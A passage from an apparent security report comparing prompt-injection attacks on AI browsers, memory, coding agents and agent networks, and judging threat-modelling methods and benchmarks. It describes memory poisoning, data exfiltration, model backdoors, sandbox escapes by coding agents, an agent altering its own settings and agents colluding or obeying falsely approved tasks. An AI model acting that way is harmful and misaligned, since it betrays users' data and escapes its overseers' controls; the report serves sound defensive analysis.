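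The widest demonstration came in August, when the security company Zenity Labs made five assistants act against their users, according to Notebookcheck (2026). The assistants were Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, Atlas and Copilot in Microsoft Edge. An email, a calendar invitation or a link under a social media post was enough, and the victim did not have to click on anything. Zenity had first shown the attack on Comet in March.

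These results don't necessarily contradict the developers' figures. A researcher needs only one attack that works, while a benchmark measures how often a fixed set of attacks succeeds. The demonstrations show that attacks by this route are still possible, but not how likely a typical user is to encounter one that works.

Callahan reported in Forkast that Zenity called its finding a new vulnerability class, "Intent Collision". The argument is based on the same-origin policy, which browsers have used for three decades to stop one website from reading another's data. But an AI assistant works across sites on the user's behalf, so text on one page can affect the user's account on another site.

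Losing that barrier makes attacks more damaging, but it probably does not create a new class of vulnerability. Zenity's attack would fail if the assistant ignored instructions from the page, even though the assistant could still work across sites. Restoring the barrier would also stop the attack, but it would remove much of what people use the assistant for. Callahan added that some companies declined to fix the problem.

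Another claim of novelty appears in Adversa AI's *Top Agentic AI security resources* (2026), a security company's digest of recent work. It lists a July paper on "agent data injection", in which an attacker disguises instructions as trusted background information. The researchers tested the attack on Claude in Chrome and three coding agents. This too is a variant by the design test, but it matters for the fix, because a check on authority would have to rely on something outsiders can't imitate rather than on how official a passage looks.

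Some flaws in AI browsers don't depend on whose instructions the model follows. In July 2026 the company Manifold Security found that another browser extension could forge a user's click and make Claude for Chrome start one of nine built-in tasks, which included reading Gmail, Google Docs and the user's calendar. The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) reported that Claude for Chrome never checked whether the click was real. Manifold had told Anthropic about the flaw in May, and the attack still worked eight releases later.

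According to The Hacker News (2026), the flaw can be exploited only if the victim has already installed a malicious extension that can run on Claude's website, and even then, Claude for Chrome by default asks for approval before it acts. Anthropic had responded to an earlier version of the flaw by allowing other extensions to trigger only a fixed list of tasks. Like many fixes for prompt injection, this restricted the possible actions without blocking the source of the instructions.

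The flaw belongs to an older class, in which a program trusts a signal without verifying who sent it. The remedy is for the software to check the click. Having the model check the authority of every sentence would not help, because the forged click makes the request appear to come from the user. Malicious extensions have also been a problem elsewhere. In September, The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) reported that researchers had used one extension to hijack AI features in five products. Some of the demonstrations could reach files, sensors and browser data.

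Isolation, the precaution Anthropic recommended from the start, has also proved imperfect. Adversa's digest describes a July review of seven escapes from the restricted environments in which coding agents run. The agents usually escaped by writing files that trusted programs outside the environment later ran, and rarely broke through directly. In a related case, hidden text on a web page made Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, change its own settings and start a server that the attacker controlled. The digest reports that this flaw has since been fixed.

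### ChatGPT's memory

OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT in February 2024. Willison (2024) explained in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* that OpenAI had given the model a tool for saving notes, which then became part of its input in every later conversation. Users could read and delete the notes in the settings. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI introduces "Memory" feature for ChatGPT Plus users* (2024) that OpenAI opened the feature on 29 April to all paying Plus subscribers outside Europe and Korea.

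VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's launch precautions were meant to reduce bias in what ChatGPT remembered and to stop it from saving sensitive details, such as information about a user's health, unless the user asked. These precautions address what the model might save on its own and would not prevent an outsider from getting it to save something else.

An analyst could have spotted that danger from Willison's description. ChatGPT could already read web pages and documents that strangers had written, and it could now save notes that would enter every future conversation. Greshake and colleagues had demonstrated this combination a year earlier with their simple notebook.

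Learn Prompting's *Hacking ChatGPT's Memory System using Prompt Injection* dates Rehberger's discovery of the weakness in ChatGPT's memory to May 2024. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT* describes three ways to plant a note in that memory: through a connected app, an uploaded document or image, and a web page. Digital Scholarship's *Hacker Plants False Memories in ChatGPT to Steal User Data in Perpetuity* quotes an Ars Technica account of how Rehberger got ChatGPT to record that a user was 102 years old, lived in the Matrix and thought the Earth was flat.

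Counting from Willison's post on 14 February, the interval was 77 to 107 days, depending on the day in May. Ars Technica reported that Rehberger found the weakness within three months of the rollout, which favours the lower half of that range. Counting from the wider release on 29 April, the interval was 2 to 32 days. The shorter interval may be fairer to outside researchers, because many of them could not have used the feature before then.

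Rehberger's second report, a month after the first, described a more serious attack. Schneier recounts in *Hacking ChatGPT by Planting False Memories into Its Data* that the victim only had to ask ChatGPT to look at a link containing a malicious image. From then on, the Mac version of ChatGPT sent the attacker everything the user typed and every answer it gave. OpenAI stopped attackers from using memory to send data out this way, but outsiders could still plant notes in it. Here too, the company removed an action because it could not stop the model from following instructions in the source.

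Google's Gemini had the same weakness. OODA Loop's *New hack uses prompt injection to corrupt Gemini’s long-term memory* reports that Rehberger later planted lasting notes in Gemini's memory. Google had restricted Gemini's use of sensitive tools while it processed untrusted content, but Rehberger found a way around the restriction.

### Planted notes and delayed harm

An ordinary prompt injection usually does its harm in the same conversation where the hostile text appears, but when an agent has memory, the harm can come much later. An agent might summarise a page correctly but also save a note planted in it. Three weeks later the user asks about something else, the software adds the note to the model's input, and the answer comes out wrong. By then the page may have changed, and the note looks like something the user wanted the agent to remember.

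A test that covers only one conversation can miss both halves of the attack. If the test ends after the summary, the tester sees a correct answer. If it starts three weeks later with an empty memory, there is no saved note to affect the agent. To catch the attack, testers have to inspect what the agent saved, or carry the saved notes into another conversation and see what changes.

A simple calculation shows how misleading the first kind of test can be. Let *p* be the chance that a hostile page plants a note, and *q* the chance that the note causes harm in any one later conversation. If nobody deletes the note and the conversations are independent, the chance of harm within *k* conversations is

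*p* × (1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*).

If *p* is 50% and *q* is 10%, the chance of harm within 20 conversations is about 44%. A test that stopped after the first conversation would record no harm.

The figure for *q* is invented, but recent work suggests that the figure for *p* is realistic. In a July 2026 study described by The Next Web, researchers connected an agent to a test inbox and sent it emails that passed ordinary spam filters. In more than half of cases, the agent saved the researchers' instructions in its long-term memory without warning the user. In August, TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reported on a similar threat model from the security company Forcepoint, in which an agent stores hidden text from a web page as a "fact" and uses it in unrelated tasks weeks later.

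Chu found that no benchmark in the survey, which ran to April 2026, tested for harm that builds up across conversations. Researchers have since begun to test for it. Adversa's digest lists a July paper on GhostWriter, an attack that enters through a tool's output and takes effect later. The researchers tested it on five agents and four models. Another paper describes FARMA, an attack that alters an agent's record of its own reasoning. Both papers also propose defences, but developers have not yet agreed on how an agent should decide what to save.

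Instructions planted in an agent's memory are a new route for prompt injection, because a model that checked who had the authority to instruct it would not save or obey them. False facts are harder to classify. An agent whose job is to learn from what it reads could save a web page's false claim that a shop has closed, and it would not be following any instruction. The remedy would be to record where each note came from and how far to trust it. That makes the problem look more like data poisoning, which researchers had been studying for years before ChatGPT had a memory.

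### Four reports in July 2026

The Next Web's article reported four findings, including the forged click and the poisoned email. The other two make it hard to accept the headline's claim that the same flaw was behind all four.

In the third, Katie Paxton-Fear and two colleagues at the security company Semgrep poisoned an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. They needed about an hour, less than £75 and ten tainted training examples. The model then wrote code with a hidden security hole, even in response to requests it had not been trained on, and larger models were easier to poison than smaller ones. David Kaplan of the security company Origin built a poisoned model that secretly stole data through an email tool. Such backdoors were already on the threat lists of 2021, but giving models tools has made them more dangerous. Checking the authority of input text would not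 detect these attacks, because the input contains no hostile text.

The fourth was a study rather than an attack. The security company PromptArmor tracked 2,517 connectors, which link ChatGPT and Claude to services such as Gmail and Slack, and found that 931 of them (37%) changed over six weeks. Their suppliers added 1,686 tools to connectors already in use and rewrote 1,127 tool descriptions. Dropbox's connector went from eight tools, none of which could destroy data, to 24, four of which could.

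PromptArmor's findings imply that the number of routes through the Dropbox connector tripled, whatever the number of sources, if every Dropbox tool counts as an action. They also complicate the defence against tool poisoning that Invariant Labs had proposed, in which an application refuses to run a tool whose description has changed. At the rate PromptArmor observed, a user with ten connectors would see four or five rewritten descriptions in six weeks. Most would presumably be harmless, and users who keep approving harmless changes may stop reading them.

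The Next Web argued that in each case the model behaved correctly and the failure was in what surrounded it. That describes the forged click well. It fits the poisoned email less well, because the model saved a stranger's instructions, and it hardly fits the poisoned model at all. Adversa's digest goes further, claiming that all four attacks entered through content the agent read, but it counts the Claude for Chrome flaw twice and leaves out the poisoned model. All four findings become more serious when an agent has access to private accounts, but they need at least three different fixes. A developer who looked for a single cause could easily miss the forged click.

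### Messages between agents

Agents can now assign work to one another and use one another's results, so a message may carry an outsider's words well beyond the agent that first read them. An agent may relay an outsider's instruction to a more powerful agent, or tell another agent that a dangerous task already has approval. An instruction may also get each agent that obeys it to pass it on, so that it spreads like a computer worm.

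This capability had no single launch, so there is no launch warning to assess. The email experiment of February 2023 was the earliest demonstration of spread discussed so far, but it took place in a laboratory.

One of the best-documented relays in a real product involved ChatGPT. When a user asked about a web page, ChatGPT used a second model, SearchGPT, to read it. SearchGPT had no access to the user's saved notes, presumably so that a hostile page could not reach them. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* describes how a page could make SearchGPT include instructions for ChatGPT in its output. ChatGPT followed them, which let an attacker plant notes or extract existing ones. Tenable, a security company, first contacted OpenAI on 23 December 2024, and OpenAI had not fixed the flaw when Tenable published its notice.

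Separating the two models limited what SearchGPT could do, but the separation failed as a defense because ChatGPT treated SearchGPT's output as more trustworthy than the page it came from. A reviewer who examined each model separately could have concluded that SearchGPT had no private data to leak and that ChatGPT never read hostile pages.

Adversa's digest describes a more recent study, from July 2026, in which agents carried out harmful tasks when another agent's message falsely presented the tasks as already approved. The digest gives no success rate, so it is hard to judge how often this would happen in practice.

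Whether an instruction spreads depends on how many other agents each hijacked agent passes it to and how often they obey. If each hijacked agent passes the instruction to *k* others, and each of those obeys with probability *p*, one hijacked agent produces *k* × *p* more on average. The attack grows if that number is greater than one. In the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, attacks on single agents succeeded between 0.5% and 8.5% of the time, depending on the model. At those rates, the attack would grow only if each hijacked agent reached more than 200 others running the most resistant model, or about 12 running the least resistant. An address book could easily contain 12 people whose assistants read their email, but a team of four agents would be too small.

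This is only an illustration, because those rates come from attacks that did not have to spread. But it shows why a low success rate is less reassuring when agents are connected, and why testing one agent can't show how vulnerable the whole group is.

Zhang and colleagues go further in *From Thinker to Society*. They argue that the dangers of agent networks, including collusion between agents, the "viral infection" of harmful instructions and cascading failures, "cannot be linearly derived from lower-level vulnerabilities". The calculation supports part of this, since the success rate on one agent is not enough to predict spread. But someone who also knew how the agents were connected could make a reasonable estimate, so spread seems to be a new consequence of prompt injection more than a new cause.

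### Evidence from deployed systems

By 2026 ordinary products were passing users' text between models, sometimes without making this obvious. PromptArmor found that about two in five of Claude's connectors call other AI services. A search of someone's Zoom meetings could send the query, with any sensitive details in it, to any of ten outside AI providers using eight families of models. This is good evidence that the exposure exists, but none of the evidence comes from an attack.

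Evidence of harm is much weaker. Chu lists a compromised agent that spreads malicious instructions through a company's network as one of three "production incidents", but describes only what such an agent can do and names no company or date. Adversa's digest mentions a guide by Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, that includes a case in which upgrading a model was enough to make agents escalate through one another. The digest does not explain what the agents did, but if the account is right, the case parallels Hardy's compiler, where a change in one place made existing arrangements unsafe elsewhere.

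The same digest describes a flaw in ChatGPT's service for workplaces that let a single malicious link create a new agent under the attacker's control. The agent had access to the victim's connected services, needed no approvals, and checked the attacker's inbox every five minutes. Greshake and colleagues had predicted this kind of remote control in 2023, but with a different cause. This flaw was of an old type, in which a link makes a website act in the user's name.

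The academic literature is also sparse. Chu's survey of 116 papers has 144 entries because it counts a paper once for each combination of target and attack speed that the paper covers. Only nine entries (6.3%) concern slow attacks on coordination between agents, the wider market in tools, or governance. Chu believes that these include the most severe threats, but with so few studies, the severity ratings depend more on reasoning than on measured harm. One person classified all the papers, and the survey excluded company reports, which may contain more evidence.

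### Release, warning and first report

The table compares the three capabilities. The weakness in computer control was clearly a new route, because both demonstrations relied on a stranger's instructions. This is almost as clear for instructions planted in memory. Spread between agents is probably a new route too, since a network of models that all checked authority would not pass on a stranger's instruction. That judgement is less certain because an agent often has good reason to obey another agent, and researchers have not agreed on how it should verify the other's authority.

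Collusion between agents is the best candidate for a new class of vulnerability. Agents might cooperate against their users' wishes without any outsider's instruction, so checking whether outsiders have the authority to instruct them would not prevent it. But it is unclear whether this is a vulnerability in the usual sense, because there may be no attacker.

| Capability | Release | Warning at launch | First public report | Interval | New class or new route? |
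|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer control | 22 October 2024 | Explicit warning about instructions in web pages and images | Martin, 24 October 2024; Rehberger, by 25 October | 2 days for Martin; at most 3 for Rehberger | New route (secure) |
| Memory | February 2024 as a test; 29 April 2024 for Plus subscribers | Reported precautions covered bias and sensitive data | Rehberger, May 2024 | 77–107 days from 14 February; 2–32 days from 29 April | New route for planted instructions (fairly secure); false facts are closer to data poisoning (less secure) |
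| Messages between agents | No single date | No single launch warning | Greshake and colleagues, February 2023, in a laboratory | No start date to count from | New route for spreading instructions (probable); collusion may be a new class (very uncertain) |

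## Choosing a checklist or threat-modelling method

Answering the five questions about a new capability shows where outsiders gain influence, but an analyst still has to check the answers for omissions and decide what to fix. Several established methods can help, and most of them produce a threat model, a written account of who might attack a system, how, and for what purpose.

In some methods the analyst reasons from the system's design, and in others compares the system with a catalogue of known attacks. The difference matters most for a new class of vulnerability, because a catalogue can't include an attack that nobody has reported. Many recent methods combine the two, so it is easy to credit design reasoning with a finding that came from the catalogue.

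A useful test of each method is whether it would have pointed to prompt injection if applied in early 2022 to a translation service that puts a stranger's text into a template and sends it to an instruction-following model. The answers can only be judgements, because anyone applying the test now already knows about the attack.

### STRIDE

STRIDE is a widely used method from Microsoft, named after six kinds of threat: spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action that nobody can then prove), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining powers one should not have). *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The analyst draws a diagram of the outside parties, processes, data stores and the flows between them. STRIDE matches each type of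 element with certain threats, such as information disclosure for a data store. The analyst checks each element for those threats, producing a list for the team to rank and fix.

STRIDE had a suitable category for prompt injection, elevation of privilege, but offered little help in thinking of the attack. In the translation service, a stranger who submits text can gain the developer's power to set the task. An analyst would have recognised this only by suspecting that the model might obey the text, and nothing about an arrow labelled "text to translate" suggests that. Tampering fits less well, because it would have led the analyst to ask whether someone could alter the text on its way to the model, when the service already lets strangers write the text themselves.

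Later adaptations suggest that others found the six headings insufficient. *ASTRIDE* (2025) adds a seventh for attacks specific to AI agents, because traditional frameworks did not effectively capture threats such as prompt injection. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) reinterprets the original headings for generative AI and redefines tampering as poisoning of data or models, which permanently changes a model's behaviour. This could lead an analyst to overlook prompt injection, which leaves the model unchanged, although STRIDE-AI's trial did include ten injections delivered through retrieved documents.

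Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues also ran a field test of three methods on a small company's system that reads customers' emails and attachments and writes market reports. They concentrated on the four of the system's ten processes that used generative AI. A 2024 method based on STRIDE did not list prompt injection for any of the four. The other two methods listed it for all four, but one came with a set of attack categories that included prompt injection, and the other drew on public catalogues.

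This result comes from only one system and depends partly on how the researchers matched threats to categories. The STRIDE-based method listed evasion, which they described as manipulating inputs that outsiders control to change the model's behaviour or bypass its intended logic. A more generous reader could have counted that as prompt injection. The definition of evasion in the 2021 threat lists was equally open to interpretation.

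### Asset-centred modelling

*Threat Modeling for AI*, by three Intel researchers (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025), starts from the things an attacker might want to read, change or block. It lists eight types of asset: inputs, outputs, details about outputs (such as confidence scores), datasets, model parameters, settings, the criteria for checking a model, and the results of those checks. It also lists nine things an attacker might be able to do to an asset: four degrees of reading, four of writing, and blocking access.

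They link prompt injection to a form of write access called "Contribute", the ability to add data without reading the rest. For example, someone who controls a tool's description can add text to the prompt without being able to see or change the user's request in it.

The method has five steps:

1. Describe each known attack by the access it requires.
2. Record what attackers could do to each asset within the product.
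3. State and justify assumptions about components made elsewhere, such as another company's model.
4. Match the known attacks to the recorded access.
5. Choose defences.

A backdoor attack, for instance, requires the attacker to contribute training data and to make limited changes to later inputs. If a product allows only one of these, the analyst records the attack as out of scope and explains why.

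In early 2022, an analyst using this method would have correctly recorded that strangers could contribute to the translation service's input and so influence its output. But the same entry would describe a film-review classifier, where a stranger can affect the label but not the task. Breaking the input into its parts, as Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues encourage, would have helped more, because it would have put the stranger's text next to the developer's instructions. The matching step would still have found nothing, since no list yet contained prompt injection. The researchers also knew about prompt injection when they chose their nine kinds of access, so a 2022 version might have lacked "Contribute".

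The method's clearest advantage comes after someone discovers an attack, when a team can add one entry to its list and compare it with the existing records for every product. In September 2022, a company with such records could have quickly found which of its products were exposed to prompt injection. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues have built software to automate the matching, but they support the method only with their own worked examples and don't compare it with other methods.

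### Hazard analysis with STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a safety engineering method used in industries including aviation, rail and cars. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes four stages. First, the analyst identifies the losses people want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. Second, they map which people and programs give commands to which others. Third, they consider whether harm could follow if each command were missing, wrong, badly timed or of the wrong duration. Fourth, they work out what could cause each unsafe command. The results include rules the system must obey.

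Several older safety methods focus on broken parts. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) rejected fault trees, which trace an accident back to failed components, and failure mode and effects analysis, which lists the ways each component can fail. They also rejected hazard and operability studies, which assume a clear design intent and no adversary. Prompt injection supports their choice because it can happen when the software combines the developer's instructions with outside text as intended and the model follows a request as it was trained to do. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the general point that a loss can occur even when every component works properly.

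STPA suits a product such as Remoteli.io's Twitter bot better than it suits a bare model. The loss would be damage to the company's reputation, and the hazard would be a public reply that the company would never approve. The analyst would then ask why the bot might post such a reply. The model might make a mistake, or a tweet might give it a conflicting instruction. STPA diagrams use separate arrows for commands and feedback, so the analyst would have had to decide whether a stranger's tweet was a command or feedback. Realising that it could be both would have amounted to discovering prompt injection. An analyst who followed the designers' intentions would have drawn the tweet as information for the bot to answer, and missed the problem.

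The exercise might still have led to a useful safeguard. A rule that someone must approve each reply would protect the company from both injected instructions and ordinary mistakes.

In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) describe a leak that involves no attacker. A user books a medical appointment that clashes with a meeting. An assistant that can list events, change them and send emails moves the meeting, but reveals the reason to a colleague. To prevent such leaks, Doshi and colleagues start from what each affected person values, treat the opposite of each value as a possible loss, and derive a rule that emails must exclude anything private from the recipient. They want software outside the model to enforce the rule. It would then also stop the leak if an outsider's instruction caused it, even if the analyst had never considered such an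 attack.

However, STPA does not automatically include an attacker. *SAMD* (2026) describes an extension, STPA-Sec, that adds one. It also notes that three software tools for STPA deal only with failing devices, not malicious data. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI tools that carry out safety analyses, and identifies a hazard in which a tampered system description steers the analysis. This hazard resembles indirect prompt injection, but that attack was well known by 2026, so the finding is weak evidence that STPA would have revealed it in 2022.

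STPA also requires the analyst to start from a loss. In January 2022, an analyst at OpenAI who examined only the model would have had few losses to consider, because the model could only return text. A developer whose product published that text would have had more to consider.

### The public catalogues

An analyst uses a catalogue by going through its entries and recording which apply to the product. No entry would have pointed to prompt injection in early 2022, because the earliest known report was a private email from Preamble that May.

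The catalogues now cover prompt injection well. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) note in *SoK: PIAtlas* that OWASP has put it first in every edition of its list for language-model applications since 2023. The other nine entries in the 2025 edition are sensitive information disclosure, supply-chain weaknesses, poisoning, careless output handling, excessive agency, system prompt leaks, weaknesses in stored text representations, misinformation and unbounded resource consumption.

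ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI, is organised by the stages of an attack, from reconnaissance to final impact. An analyst checks whether an attacker could carry out each step against the product, and treats the attack as relevant if every step is possible. This method is more informative than a top-ten list but takes longer. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues object that the analyst has to examine the product again for each attack.

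NIST's taxonomy covers attacks on machine learning more generally. Damianakis and Psounis found that it shares little with the OWASP and MITRE catalogues beyond the division between direct and indirect injection. An analyst who switches catalogues may therefore notice different things, but can't easily combine the counts from each.

Damianakis and Psounis catalogue prompt injections by how attackers construct them. They treat poisoned tool descriptions, planted memories and messages between agents as new channels for familiar constructions, which supports the view that these are variants of one class. They also set explicit criteria for adding and removing classes, and describe the catalogue's coverage as a hypothesis that new attacks could disprove. Without such criteria, people using a catalogue can fit every new attack under an existing heading and never notice that the catalogue is incomplete.

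An analyst can use a system's design to decide where to look and a catalogue to decide what to look for. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) describes this approach for a healthcare assistant. The researchers applied STRIDE to each element, added entries from ATLAS and OWASP, and treated every flow of data across eight security boundaries as a possible attack route. In 2022, an analyst following that last rule would have noticed the risk of a stranger's text entering a prompt, even if the catalogue had been empty.

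### What an empty cell can mean

*Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) examines which attacks researchers test for. The team collected 932 papers published between 2023 and the first half of 2026 and used a language model to extract 6,366 mentions of attacks on finished models. Merging duplicates left 2,521 distinct attacks, one of which had appeared under 29 names.

They organised these into 507 types and placed each in a table with four rows and six columns. The rows, based on STRIDE, represent the attacker's target: bypassing a model's safety training, hijacking a system or its tools, stealing information, or disrupting a service. The columns represent the technique, defined by the defence it gets past.

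The three main benchmarks cover at most six of the 24 cells. HarmBench covers four cells that involve bypassing safety training, two of them only partly. InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same two cells, which involve indirect injection. Three further benchmarks add no cells. Coverage rises to about 80% when cells are weighted by the number of attack types they contain, because the benchmarks focus on the attacks that researchers study most.

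Nineteen cells contain at least one attack type, but the main benchmarks test only five of those cells. The other 14 are the best guide to where more testing would help, because attacks of these types already exist. For example, no benchmark covers service disruption, yet one published attack made models generate up to 46 times as many tokens. The models still answered correctly, so a benchmark that checks only the content of answers would have missed the attack.

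Five cells contain no attack types. An analyst can use an empty cell as a prompt to ask whether the product has that target and that weakness in its defences, and whether anyone has looked for such attacks. But a cell may also be empty because of how the researchers drew the table. One of the five is information theft by indirect injection, which Greshake and colleagues demonstrated in 2023 and which InjecAgent and AgentDojo both test. That cell is probably empty because the researchers classify an attack as hijacking if the model has to take an action. They also acknowledge that published attacks matching another empty cell are in neighbouring cells.

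The boundaries between cells are also uncertain. When a second language model re-sorted 200 attacks, it chose the same cell for only 80.5% of them, so an analyst should check the neighbouring cells and the rules for filling them before treating a gap as a discovery.

Of the 507 types, 106 appeared in none of the papers. Iyer and colleagues added them from other security literature or by reasoning about possible threats. Security researchers have already demonstrated one of these, injection through a calendar invitation, on real products, so a type's absence from the papers does not mean it is untried.

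Iyer and colleagues estimate that about 18% of newly reported attacks are novel. They counted 1,173 claims of novelty among 6,366 mentions of attacks, so the percentage falls when papers discuss more old attacks. When each distinct attack is counted once, 1,133 of 2,521 (about 45%) were still classed as novel after checks. Both figures count new techniques, most of which would be variants in this report's terms, so neither measures how often a new class appears.

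A table like this is better at revealing untested combinations of known targets and techniques than at revealing a new class. Iyer and colleagues derived the columns from published attacks, so a similar table from 2021 would probably have had no column for overriding instructions. In a simpler table based on that year's threat lists, prompt injection would have fallen under attacks that corrupt a model's answers through its input. That cell would already have been full of adversarial examples, so nobody would have noticed a gap.

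### Whether the safeguards work

Once a method produces a list of threats, the team has to choose safeguards. The review by Truong-Le and colleagues shows that there is little evidence to guide that choice. They screened 186 sources on attacks against agents, kept 98, and identified 284 distinct attacks and 452 safeguards.

| Class of attack | Distinct attacks |
|---|---|
| Tools, MCP and actions | 70 |
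| Prompt injection and hijacked actions | 57 |
| Add-on skills and supply chains | 51 |
| Poisoned memory and retrieved documents | 34 |
| Computer use and coding agents | 24 |
| Backdoors | 19 |
| Several agents | 18 |
| Goals and planning | 11 |

The sources linked safeguards to attacks in 660 pairs, but researchers had directly assessed only 278 (42%). Truong-Le and colleagues rated the protection strong in 32 of those 278, partial in 107 and limited in 139. If a team chooses a safeguard because a paper recommends it for an attack, there is less than an even chance that anyone has directly assessed that combination.

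Few of the 452 safeguards help after an attack has succeeded. Fourteen repair damage, for example by cleaning an agent's memory, and two support recovery, for example by keeping records for an investigation. This shortage matters most when an attacker has planted notes.

The counts measure what researchers have published, not which attacks are common. They also depend on how the reviewers divided the attacks. Two reviewers produced 367 different attack records between them before settling their differences, and only 164 appeared in both sets. When both had recorded and classified the same attack, they agreed on its class 79% of the time. The eight classes are therefore more reliable than the total of 284.

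### Cost, and signs of failure

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Would it have pointed to prompt injection in early 2022? | When it is worth the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | A diagram of data flows | Threats to each part of the system | Only if the analyst already suspected that the model might obey the text | The model sits within a lot of ordinary software |
| Asset-centred modelling | Assets and the access outsiders have to them | Known attacks that apply, with reasons | It would have recorded the exposure but not the attack | A company has many products or relies on other companies' models |
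| STPA | Possible losses and a map of who commands what | Unsafe actions and rules to prevent them | Probably the harm, for a product that published text; possibly the cause | An agent could do serious or irreversible damage |
| OWASP, ATLAS and NIST | A description of the product | Known attacks that apply | No | Almost always, as a minimum |

Starting with a short catalogue takes the least effort, and many developers still need one. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues asked seven members of the company's development team about the results of the field test, and one called prompt injection "a real eye-opener", nearly four years after it became public. The developers had read a report on the three methods but had not applied them, so their answers are better evidence of what they had not known than of how easy the methods are to use.

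STRIDE takes more work, and an earlier study that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues cite found it relatively slow and prone to missing threats. STPA can take longer still. Mylius describes a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects that would probably have prevented at least four major incidents if discovered earlier. That was little effort for a company of Google's size, but a small developer might reasonably examine only the one or two worst losses. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) reports that language models worked through the STPA checklist effectively, which could reduce the work, though people still have to judge the results.

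When a capability changes, an analyst can start with the five questions, which none of these methods replaces. The analyst can then check the catalogues for known attacks on the new routes, and use STPA only for actions that would be hard to undo. Automated search is better suited to finding new wordings of a known attack.

A failed exercise can still produce a long and tidy document. One sign of failure is that every threat comes from the catalogue the team started with, so the team has checked for known attacks but learned nothing from the design. Another is that a category of threats is empty when the system's design suggests it shouldn't be. In the field test, none of the three methods found any threats from careless handling of outputs, although the system turned customers' emails into reports for other people to use. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues noticed such gaps by comparing the results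 with a separate list, and other teams can do the same.

Disagreement between analysts is harder to interpret. Carlucci and colleagues expect different people using STPA to find different hazards, which they consider normal for methods that rely on judgement. Little overlap between two independent analyses suggests that both are incomplete. Close agreement is less reassuring if both analysts used the same catalogue.

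The most useful check for a new capability is to apply the method to the system as it was before the change and as it is now. If the two lists of threats are identical, either the change was harmless or the method can't represent it. A STRIDE diagram of the translation service, like the count of routes, would not have changed when OpenAI made instruction-following models the default. An analyst who noticed this could have added to the diagram that the model now carried out requests written in plain language.

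## Testing for unknown attacks before release

Testing before release mostly finds new variants of known attacks, because the organisers usually decide beforehand what will count as a success. A threat model gives a team a list of suspected weaknesses to test. Red teaming (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses) could also reveal a class of vulnerability that nobody had suspected, but only if testers are allowed to report things the organisers didn't ask for.

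### What testers look for

Developers often invite experts to check for dangers the developers already have in mind. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual process. Evaluators, sometimes with subject specialists, list the ways a model could cause harm, design a simpler proxy task for each, and try to get the model to do it. If the model succeeds, the developer is supposed to hold back the release or fix the problem. An expert may still notice something they weren't asked to look for. Preamble's team found prompt injection while checking for leaks of training data, and had no scoring rule that would have excluded the finding.

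A public competition attracts far more people but gives them a narrower goal. The competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran counted only specified harmful actions, so getting an agent to do other kinds of damage would have scored nothing. People can still be very inventive within such limits. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) reports that people attacking a live defence used several techniques far more often than standard test sets do. The usual benchmarks for agents cover only two to four of the six broad groups of technique in the paper's catalogue.

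In automated search, a language model writes the attacks and a program checks whether the target carried out the injected task, sometimes with a second model as judge. The attacking model can make hundreds of attempts and learn from its failures. As in a competition, an attack counts as a success only if it produces an outcome that the organisers specified.

Early trials on a prototype probably offer the best chance of finding a new class of vulnerability, because testers can start from what the new capability does. Greshake and colleagues did this with a chat program they built, and counted anything an attacker could make it do as a finding. Developers can run such trials before anyone else, and OpenAI could have run them during its long beta test of instruction-following models. But a prototype may behave differently from the finished product.

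### A larger collection and a weaker defence

Developers often train a model on the attacks they find to make it resist them. If a search keeps finding the same technique, the training may leave the model open to others. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tested this with two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Each tool attacked the same small models on 560 practice tasks, and the researchers kept every injection that worked. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on each collection and tried three kinds of attack absent from its training. This final test used 40 tasks from a different benchmark, and they scored each model by the attack that worked best against it.

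The final attacks hijacked the model trained on PISmith's injections in 19 of the 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the model trained on RL-Hammer's, even though PISmith had done better on the practice tasks. Against the model Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.75% of those tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282.

The researchers repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama-8B, and a second training method. The two methods are reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts the tasks itself and earns a reward for completing the user's task without carrying out the injected one, and supervised training, in which it learns to copy the actions it took when there was no attack. The last column of the table shows results for PIPETTE, the researchers' own system.

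| | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working injections collected, Qwen3-4B | 4,282 | 7,132 | 8,299 |
| Tasks hijacked after reinforcement learning, of 40 | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Tasks hijacked after supervised training, of 40 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Working injections collected, Llama-8B | 1,671 | 1,783 | 2,112 |
| Tasks hijacked after reinforcement learning, of 40 | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Tasks hijacked after supervised training, of 40 | 6 | 8 | 2 |

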